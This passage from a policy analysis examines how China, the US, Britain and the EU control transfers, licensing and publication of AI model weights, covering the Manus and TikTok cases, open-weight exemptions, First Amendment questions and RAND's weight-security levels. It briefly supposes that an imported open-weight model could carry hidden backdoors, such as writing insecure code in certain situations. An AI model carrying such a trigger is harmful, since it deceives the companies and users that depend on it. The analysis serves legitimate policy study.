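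The screening rules require the parties to a prohibited deal to restore the situation that existed before the investment. According to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), Meta began unwinding its Manus deal at the start of June. It barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

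In August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Those users could back up their data and restore it afterwards, but they lost access for two days. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reports that by September 2 the original founders were running Manus as an independent company again. Its new ownership was less clear, though eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* relays a Reuters report that the Chinese company Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder.

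The order took the company away from Meta but may not have taken away the technology. Meta had about five months before it put up the barrier, and deleting users' data doesn't remove what Meta's engineers learned from Manus's code and staff. As with a late American order to sell a company, the buyer could already have copied any valuable weights.

The order also hurt Chinese founders, who can no longer count on selling to an American buyer. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on them. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted the abandoned sales or the founders who now start their companies abroad so that China has nothing to review.

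### China's draft list of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export catalogue. The draft would fill much of the gap that the Manus case exposed. Rong (2026) says the case helped bring about the change, in a Chinese magazine article titled *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*.

The catalogue has two categories. An exporter can apply for a license to export a restricted technology, but a prohibited one can't leave at all. Rong's article gives the main conditions for large models:

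| Model | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category | Prohibited |
| Trained on "important data", a less sensitive category | Restricted |
| Training took at least 10^26 operations | Restricted |
| Has at least 2 trillion parameters | Restricted |
| Ranks among the ten most capable in the world | Restricted |

A model is restricted if it meets any one of these conditions. If a Shanghai laboratory had trained the hypothetical one-terabyte model, the model would be restricted because its training took 2×10^26 operations, even though its one trillion parameters are only half the draft's threshold.

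The compute threshold matches the one in ECCN 4E091, but the ranking condition is new. It would cover a highly capable model trained with too little compute to meet the threshold. It also makes a model's legal status depend on other companies' releases, which could push a tenth-place model out of the top ten. A developer negotiating a license agreement over several months might not know whether it will need permission at the end. A model can also easily rank in the top ten on one test but not on another.

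Rong also lists entries for agent systems that can break a job into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose among at least 200 outside tools, if they also reach set levels of accuracy or success. Those entries could apply to a company like Manus even if it had built its product on someone else's weights. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defense and core government work.

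The draft is much clearer than US law about whether giving access to a model is an export. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese company can let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API without an export license. Installing the model on local machines abroad is an export, which strongly suggests that the controls cover weights. If the Chinese company puts the model in its own cloud overseas, it can get an automatic license, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

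In January 2025, BIS made a similar distinction between using a model and holding a copy, but Lutnick ignored it in his June 2026 order.

### Publishing a model is easier than selling it

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. Rong applies this to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 would not, because it is closed-weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its developer has already published the weights.

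A company that wants to publish a restricted model in the future would need only an automatic license. The spokesperson said such exports could basically go ahead as soon as the company reported them.

Under these rules, Baidu would have to apply for an ordinary export license to give one Brazilian bank a copy of the weights of its model ERNIE 5.0, but would need only an automatic license to publish them for everyone, including that bank and the US military. If the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from adversaries, publication should require the ordinary license and the transfer to a single bank the automatic one.

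The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy than as a security measure. A foreign company that buys exclusive technology gains an advantage over Chinese competitors, whereas those competitors can also use a published model, which may attract foreign users to Chinese developers. The ministry said the controls were for security, but it also said it wanted to support open-source development.

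An automatic license also leaves the government more power than an exemption would. The company has to report before it publishes, and officials could later decide that some releases no longer qualify. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If the authorities impose limits, they will already have a procedure for published weights.

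### Registration before the list is final

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) asked for comments on the draft by November 15, and no final version has been widely reported. But a registration rule took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list, and the rule also covers exports they had started but not finished.

The duty covers sales of the technology, license agreements for its use abroad, and deals in which a foreign party becomes its owner or actual controller. The exporter must identify the recipient and the destination country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price. The announcement doesn't require the exporter to wait for approval.

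This lets China's government count such deals with little effort before deciding how strictly to control them, while US officials have no equivalent way to do so.

The weak point is that companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. A developer can easily count parameters but may be less sure whether its agent completes 90 percent of its subtasks. A company that wants to avoid attention could choose a test on which its agent scores below that threshold.

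### The TikTok algorithm

China had already used its catalogue to gain a say over an AI license agreement. In August 2020, President Trump issued an executive order against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and pressed for a sale of its US business. Three weeks later, according to the law firm Clifford Chance, China updated its catalogue, adding entries that included "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". This describes the kind of algorithm that chooses videos for TikTok's users. A later version of the entry, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes technology that learns users' preferences through continuous training on massive data.

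ByteDance now needed permission to transfer the algorithm, even if it licensed the technology instead of selling it. China's regulations on technology trade treat a license to use patents or secret know-how as an export. For restricted technology, the exporter must get preliminary approval before it starts substantive negotiations, and then an export license after it signs the contract. The ministry can therefore stop a deal before the two companies have agreed on a price.

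In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. That September, after talks in Madrid, Chinese officials said that China and the United States had reached a basic agreement that included licensing TikTok's algorithm. They added that China would review the technology export and the license agreement under its own laws.

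The deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of a new joint venture that took over data protection and the algorithm for US users, according to Chambers and the companies' announcement. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and the American company Oracle stores the algorithm in its US cloud. According to earlier press reports, ByteDance would keep owning the original technology and license a copy. China hasn't published an export license, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it approved or on what terms.

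The license agreement had to satisfy two governments with conflicting demands. China could refuse to let the technology leave, while the 2024 US law forbids ByteDance and the new company to cooperate in running a recommendation algorithm. A copy that the American side retrains and operates alone comes closer to satisfying both governments than a service run from Beijing would. Critics in Congress still asked whether a licensed algorithm was independent of ByteDance, which depends on contract terms that the public hasn't seen.

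TikTok is the best evidence that a control on license agreements can matter. More than five years after China listed the technology, ByteDance had not had to sell it outright. Lawsuits, a change of policy under President Biden and Trump's repeated delays in enforcing the 2024 law account for much of that time, but every proposed buyer had to plan for the possibility that the app would come without its algorithm.

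### Britain's power over intellectual property

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, covers assets as well as companies. An asset can be an idea, a technique or information with economic value, and the Act's examples include algorithms, source code and software. The Act doesn't mention model weights, but a court seems very unlikely to exclude them.

A minister who reasonably suspects a risk to national security can examine a deal that gives someone the right to use such an asset, to use it more than before or to control how others use it. The customer doesn't have to buy shares or even be foreign. CFIUS has no power to review the hypothetical developer's license agreement with the Abu Dhabi company, but the British government could review it if the developer were based in London.

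The first deal that Britain blocked under the Act was a license agreement. The University of Manchester planned to license its know-how on two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The sensors have a tiny processor in every pixel, so they can do part of the image analysis themselves instead of sending each image to a separate computer, as an ordinary camera does. This helps a robot or drone react faster. On July 20, 2022, Business Secretary Kwasi Kwarteng prohibited the agreement on the grounds that the technology had both military and civilian uses and could help build capabilities that threatened Britain.

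The Act's main weakness is that nobody has to report a license agreement. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas, including some kinds of AI, but notification is voluntary for assets. The government learned of the Manchester case because the university asked for approval. A university with little money at stake may well do that, but a startup that needs the income to survive and expects a refusal has good reason not to.

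The British government can reopen an unreported deal for up to five years, or within six months of learning about it if that comes sooner. This is useful when the asset is a factory or a patent. With model weights, a minister who discovered a transfer after a year could order the customer to delete them, but would have no reliable way to check that it had.

The Act is also broader than it needs to be. Read literally, it lets a minister examine a business's contract for paid access to a chatbot, because the contract grants a right to use software. The government has said it expects to intervene in asset deals much less often than in purchases of companies. British companies therefore depend on officials' restraint, whereas the Chinese draft expressly excludes this kind of access.

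The government publishes a notice of each final order under the Act. No order since 2022 is widely reported to have concerned a license for an AI model. The Act's burden on business seems modest. The government received 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025 and cleared about 95 percent of those it reviewed without a detailed assessment. But most of these concerned purchases of companies, so the figures are a poor guide to the burden of routinely reviewing license agreements.

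### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU has a common framework for investment screening, but national governments make the decisions. Under the current regulation, adopted in 2019, a government may consider an investment's effect on critical technologies, including AI. The Commission can give an opinion on a deal but can't block it.

In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on a replacement for the 2019 regulation. It would require every member state to screen foreign investments in a common set of sensitive areas, including AI. It would also cover purchases by EU companies that foreigners control. The second change responds to a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Hungary, which had stopped a Hungarian company with owners outside the EU from buying a gravel quarry. The court held that the 2019 regulation didn't cover a purchase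 by a company based in the EU. The new rules won't apply until 18 months after they enter into force, so they can't govern any deal signed in 2026.

Both the old and the new EU regulations cover investment. A customer that pays for a copy of a model without acquiring a lasting stake in a European business isn't investing in one, so the EU framework has the same gap as CFIUS.

Some national laws go further. Italy's "golden power" law allows the government to veto certain decisions by companies with strategic assets, including decisions to transfer technology. In June 2022 the government stopped Robox, which makes control systems for robots, from licensing technology to Efort, a Chinese company that already owned part of it. A developer in a country without such a law could sign the same agreement freely.

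The EU's other instrument is its dual-use regulation of 2021, which controls exports of civilian items with military uses. Sending software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export, so the regulation could cover a transfer of weights. But the control list has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. An update that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, but not models. The list does include some software specially designed to help break into computers. That entry probably wouldn't apply to a general-purpose model that is good at this, because the model wasn't specially designed for it.

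The remaining option is the clause on unlisted items, which lets a national authority tell an exporter that it needs permission because an item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This works much like an "is informed" letter from BIS and has the same drawback that the authority must first hear about the deal. Member states can also add their own controls for reasons of public security. Several have done this for quantum computers and chip technology, but none is known to have done it for model weights.

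Under the US rule of January 2025, the French laboratory in the earlier example would have needed permission from Washington to license its closed-weight model to a bank in Brazil, and probably would not have got it. As of December 2026, it would not normally need anyone's permission under EU law.

### Stopping a license agreement without shares

The table compares how each system would treat a foreign customer that wants a copy of some weights and no stake in the developer.

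| System | Can officials stop the agreement? | Must the parties report it? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, export catalogue | Yes, if the technology is listed | Yes | TikTok's algorithm |
| China, investment review | Only if the contract gives control | Yes, in listed sectors | Manus |
| Britain, 2021 Act | Yes | No | University of Manchester |
| EU, investment screening | No, but some national laws allow it | Depends on the country | Robox, in Italy |
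| EU, dual-use rules | Only if the item is listed or officials intervene | Only if one of these applies | None known for AI models |

Among these governments, only China has both the power to refuse such agreements and a reporting requirement written with large AI models in mind. Britain could come close to this by requiring notice of license agreements that transfer closed weights above some threshold, since it already has the power to stop them. The requirement would affect few British developers.

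There is little evidence that this screening protects a country. Kwarteng's order prevented the license agreement, but the Manchester researchers had been publishing papers about their chips for years, and there is no public evidence of whether the Chinese company later built something similar without them. The university lost income from the license and has never said how much.

The reported harm is clearest for Manus, whose users lost access and whose founders had to look for $1 billion to buy back the company. Much of this happened because Meta closed the purchase before China objected. A government that required approval before closing, and enforced the requirement, would spare the parties most of this harm and have a better chance of keeping the technology in the country.

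## Published weights, the open-source exemption and free speech

China's draft rules would make it easier for a developer to publish a large model than to sell one copy to a foreign bank. US export law has the same effect because, with a few exceptions, BIS doesn't regulate published technology. It exempted published weights even while model weights were on the control list.

### What counts as published

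eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Someone can do this by posting it on an open website, putting it in a public library, handing it out at an open conference or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it. A developer who posts weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download therefore removes them from the regulations, whatever the model can do.

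BIS said in an older set of questions and answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, that the EAR didn't cover technology that a transaction itself made public. Researchers could therefore send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a license. The same reasoning answers the possible objection that the first upload sends out technology that isn't public yet.

BIS has made exceptions for some gun files and for encryption software, which stays under the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. The gun exception, made in 2020 after years of litigation over a Texas company's plans for a plastic pistol, covers files posted online that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm. A written description of the same gun is still free to publish. Weights are closer to the printer file than to the description, since anyone with enough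 chips can run them as they are. BIS could probably write a similar exception for weights above some threshold, but it would have to defend the rule in court.

### Selling one copy and giving away every copy

When BIS listed closed weights in January 2025, it also wrote security guidelines for the data centers that would hold them. BIS called for server core areas without windows, either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system, and storage devices that no other organization used. At the end of the guidelines, BIS wrote that none of this should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

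The hypothetical company would have needed an export license to send its weights to a single bank in Brazil, but it could have posted the same file on a public website without telling BIS. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls on Advanced Chips and AI Models* (2025), a Chinese company that had trained a closed model on US-controlled chips would have needed a BIS license to transfer it to another Chinese company inside China, but not to publish it.

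BIS removed the list entry in November 2026, but the difference would return with any new entry unless BIS also changed § 734.7. The difference probably applies to "is informed" letters too, because they cover only items subject to the EAR. If BIS still holds the view in its old questions and answers, Anthropic needed a license in June to let a Canadian hospital use Fable 5 but could have published the weights worldwide without one. Nobody expected Anthropic to publish them, and the government would surely have looked for another way to stop publication.

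The exclusion also subjects cautious developers to more control than those who publish their weights. Suppose the company gives its weights to 50 foreign university laboratories on condition that they don't share them. Because of that restriction, the weights don't count as published, and a control on closed weights would apply to all 50 transfers. If the company dropped the condition and posted the weights publicly, the control would no longer apply.

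### Why BIS left publication alone

One practical defense of the exemption is that a published file has no particular buyer for officials to vet. A control would have to stop the upload or require the developer to check who is downloading. An article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Developers outside US jurisdiction could still publish their models. A second article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and startups toward Chinese models, because many of them can't afford to depend on closed ones.

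Publishing weights also has benefits that a private sale lacks. NTIA found in 2024 that open weights let less wealthy groups take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and allow people to use a model without sending their data to another company. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence about the added risks to justify restrictions, though it wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models. Models have become far more capable since then, so that conclusion is weak evidence about the risks of publishing weights in late 2026.

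Critics say that the exemption leaves the largest transfer unscreened. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of the 2025 rule. The description is hard to dispute, because BIS had planned to examine a bank with a guarded server but not an anonymous download, which is a much greater risk.

A stronger charge is that the exemption gives developers an incentive to release their weights. This seems doubtful for the leading closed-weight developers, which won't give away an expensive model to avoid paperwork on one sale. It is more plausible for a developer choosing between limited and full release. Publishing a model could also have freed other companies' weights from control under ECCN 4E091, because the control's threshold rose with the best open model.

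The gap matters most when a developer is about to publish something well beyond any existing open-weight model.

### The encryption cases

Opponents of controls on publishing weights often cite the 1990s, when the US government tried to require licenses for publishing encryption software and eventually gave up. The government had long treated strong encryption as a weapon because it could hide foreign messages from American intelligence agencies. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with weak keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break one that protected a Netscape web session, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations.

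In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department told him that the program was a munition and that he would need a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. He also argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, because it made him get official permission before speaking. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

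Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with him. In 1996 President Clinton moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Patel reached the same conclusion about Commerce's rules in 1997, and a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld her decision by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, that the rules set no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants couldn't get a court to review a refusal.

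Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a license to send the same code abroad electronically. The trial judge considered code mainly functional and ruled against him. In April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code's function affects how much protection it gets, and that national security could justify some restrictions.

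The legal precedent is weaker than its reputation suggests, because neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* produced a lasting judgment that the encryption export controls were unconstitutional. The San Francisco court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the rules first. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The Cincinnati court sent *Junger* back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

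The government had been relaxing its encryption export controls for several years. In 1996 it agreed to allow exports of products with 56-bit keys, but only by companies that promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998 and let banks and some other businesses use stronger encryption. In January 2000 it allowed most commercial exports after a technical review, and it let people post source code online if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. BIS ended the email requirement for most published encryption code in 2021.

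CEPA's *Curbing Code* cites the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that sees the history of encryption export controls as a warning against controls on open-source technology such as AI. In the think tank's view, the controls left foreign internet users less secure and hurt American companies, and strong encryption was available abroad anyway. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys of the export era, which allowed attackers to break the encryption on their connections. But the controls did keep weak encryption the default in much of the world's ordinary software for years, which an official who wanted only a few years' delay might consider a partial success.

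### How far weights resemble source code

Source code was an easy case for free speech in one respect, because programmers read it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning its source code from printed books, which Americans could legally export. Doing the same with the hypothetical model would be impractical, because its weights would fill 400 million pages at two characters per parameter and 5,000 characters a page. A reader would also learn almost nothing from any of those pages.

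The central argument of *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) is that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a similar position. It says that restrictions on sending weights target the dangerous things a model can do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

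In one such case, in 2001, the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order forbidding the publisher of a hacker magazine to post a program that unlocked copy-protected films on DVD. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did, so they applied a less demanding test known as intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Cincinnati judges in *Junger* also chose intermediate scrutiny. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore overstates the law when it says that protection for code subjects prior restraints on publication to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test.

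Barthold (2026) makes the opposing case in *AI + 1A*, arguing that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about training data, goals and guardrails, much as it protects an editor's choices, and that Americans have a right to receive what a model produces. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) also warned NTIA that the First Amendment limits what the government can do about open models.

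Barthold's argument is stronger for a running model than for a file. A ban on models that criticize the president would be an attack on speech, even if officials enforced it by controlling weights. A control based on the number of operations used in training, or on a model's tested skill at cyberattacks, has little to do with the developer's opinions. Still, researchers do communicate through weights when they publish modified versions for others to examine and build on.

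No court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, its decision would depend heavily on whether the restriction worked. The government could more easily defend a delay in publishing a model far ahead of its rivals than a ban on publishing one when anybody could download a Chinese equivalent. A control on private sales would be even easier to defend, because a confidential license agreement with one bank contributes little to public debate.

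### Licensing with safeguards for speech

Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposed in October 2026 that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. This is sensible because the protections would make the procedure fairer to developers either way, and would give the system a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if weights turn out to be speech.

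The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required a short deadline and prompt review by a judge, and it made the censor go to court to justify a ban. If the hypothetical company applied for permission to publish its model under similar rules, officials might have 30 days to test it. The company could publish on day 31 unless the officials had persuaded a judge that the model was dangerous.

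Under ordinary export licensing, agencies are supposed to decide an application or refer it upward within 90 days, but the applicant can't go ahead if they are late. The 2018 export control law also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review. The *Bernstein* majority criticized very similar features in 1999. However, the Supreme Court has since required fewer procedural safeguards for permit systems that don't depend on the content of speech, such as those for events in city parks. The government would argue that testing a model for hacking ability is also content-neutral, and developers would reply that officials were examining the model's content.

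Congress has separately protected what it calls informational materials. The sanctions law bars the president from using its powers to regulate trade in these materials, directly or indirectly, and lists examples such as films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. The 2018 export control law applies the same limit to BIS. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the sanctions provision to block parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the app's users exchange videos and other informational materials.

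It is uncertain whether the protection covers weights. The provision has an exception for certain exports controlled under an older law that Congress has repealed, and the Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran exclude software subject to the EAR from the protection. Published weights aren't subject to the EAR, so they have a better claim to protection than closed weights. A developer could rely on this statute without persuading a court that weights are speech under the Constitution.

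### Controls before and after release

Export officials still have some power over open-weight models despite the exemption. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The existing rules suggest some ways to intervene before a model's weights are published. BIS can stop a private transfer of the weights while they are still closed. Training also takes large numbers of chips, so export controls on chips can affect whether a foreign laboratory has anything to publish.

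After release, BIS can't recall the file, but it can still restrict some of what people need to use it. The one-terabyte model needs at least eight Nvidia H200 chips to hold the weights in memory. Chip controls are unlikely to keep a single eight-chip server from a determined government, but they could make it harder to run the model for millions of users. BIS rules against Americans supporting foreign military-intelligence agencies can also apply, even when the technology is outside the EAR. An American consultant who adapted a published model for Russia's GRU could break those rules, although the GRU could download the model without help.

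Özcan and colleagues would add screening at the decision to publish, which comes between these stages. They propose tiered release, in which the evidence of a model's safety determines how openly its developer may share it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* summarizes the plan. Evaluators would assess the risks at a given level of capability and decide whether the developer could release the weights safely under current conditions or would need more safeguards. More advanced systems would face stricter conditions, and in future some weights might go only to verified recipients.

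This would spare most open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense. License terms are a poor substitute for screening because they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although Meta's terms forbade it. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so evaluators would have to test what the model can do without those safeguards.

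Getting every capable developer to follow the same rules would be difficult. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. A tiered rule in the United States alone would delay American models but not Chinese ones. BIS would also have to amend § 734.7, or a developer that shared its weights only with verified recipients could face export controls that a fully open competitor avoided.

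### The August 2026 testing framework

By contrast, the White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release covers the cyber abilities of state-of-the-art closed models and leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. President Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, and the White House completed it in August. The government didn't publish the text, and Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

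Tech Brew suggests two reasons for the exclusion. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights, so a safety review would achieve little, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models to compete with China. The second reason is convincing, because National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that the administration was very interested in ways to build up American open-source AI. The first is a better argument for testing than against it, because an open-weight developer can't fix or recall the copies people have already downloaded.

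The exclusion followed a summer of lobbying. In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions within hours. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) concluded that Washington and Beijing were preparing to rein in open models. Technology companies and their allies responded with an open letter and other public appeals against restricting open models.

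Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says the campaign went too far. It argues that open models create foreseeable risks, and that their developers should have to reduce those risks as other developers do. That position seems right for the few most capable models. A requirement to test models before publishing them isn't a ban, and it would help officials understand what they were allowing to be released.

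### Limits on using Chinese models

Bessent threatened to punish Moonshot, a Chinese company, for the way it had allegedly built a model, not to restrict American developers from publishing their own weights. The penalties he mentioned included placement on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties to whom Americans often need a license to supply goods, software or technology. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, but it wouldn't by itself stop an American company from downloading Moonshot's published models.

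The Record's November 2026 article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* describes a November 20, 2026 report by two Republican House committee chairs. The chairs found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later could take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

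Congress acted against TikTok because its app sent Americans' data to a company under Chinese control. A Chinese model running on Airbnb's own servers poses a somewhat different danger. It doesn't have to send anything to China, but it could contain hidden weaknesses that a buyer would find hard to detect, such as writing insecure code in certain situations. Adoption by well-known companies shows that the models are useful, but not whether they are safe or compromised.

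In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) is more concerned about dependence. She compares the free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy and argues that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell the technology around them. Weights create less dependence than a telecoms network because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer already holds, but customers may still come to rely on the developer for newer versions. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) wrote in August that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance openness against control, so American companies can't be sure that those versions will remain free.

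The chairs' proposal is legally much safer than a control on publication, because the government has wide freedom to decide what its own contractors may use and the proposal does not restrict other companies. A general ban on downloading Chinese models would be harder to defend. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The law violated the First Amendment rights of American readers, even though the foreign authors had none to assert.

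A ban on use also wouldn't keep a model's capabilities from anyone abroad. If a Chinese model can help a criminal in Minsk break into a hospital's network, it can do so whether or not DoorDash uses it. The chairs' other recommendation would increase the supply of capable weights, because every American open-weight model built to replace a Chinese one will also be available in China.

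## Theft and leaks of model weights

A license requirement can reduce theft only indirectly, because thieves don't apply for licenses. Someone who steals the hypothetical company's one-terabyte file and sends it abroad has already committed serious crimes, and an export violation adds little to the sentence they risk. Officials can make lawful holders guard their copies better as a condition of a transfer, or refuse transfers so that fewer copies exist. How much either helps depends on how well developers and their customers protect weights now, and on who is trying to steal them.

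### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of this subject uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, then described the protection a developer would need against each.

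| Security level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND counted 38 kinds of attack on model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stolen passwords. Others involve suppliers, physical access to a building, or insiders whom an attacker has bribed, blackmailed or planted. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent defenses can still lose its weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere, which is the basic security reason to care who receives copies.

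Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 a developer keeps the weights on dedicated devices and lets its staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 it builds limits on outgoing data into the hardware and vets its investors, and this vetting overlaps with the work of CFIUS. At SL5 it keeps weights it isn't using to serve customers on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

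The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operations. Some also wanted fewer than a few dozen employees to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The advice for the higher levels is therefore informed opinion, and a developer that follows all the SL4 advice can't be sure of stopping an SL4 attacker.

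RAND's scale may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI has largely removed the advantage in labor and tools that state-backed hackers had over individuals. The report is based on cases Anthropic caught among its own users, which may not be typical. If the report is right, a developer at SL2 could now face lone attackers with abilities that RAND attributed to much larger groups. Defenders can use the same models to find their weaknesses first, and it's unclear which side gains more.

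### What developers say about their own security

Developers seldom say which RAND level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gave only the speaker's personal estimate and added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Developers have a good reason to say little, since a detailed account of their defenses would help an attacker, but without one outsiders can't check their claims.

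The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale of security levels. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, rising to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for the whole industry, and Google didn't say which level it had reached.

Anthropic sets its own standards in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised many times. It applies a security standard called ASL-3 to its most capable models. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its measures to keep these models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

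Much depends on which attackers count as "most". In May 2025, eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 standard to a model, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state. Before that, the footnote expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but the newly excluded insiders are among the people best placed to take the weights.

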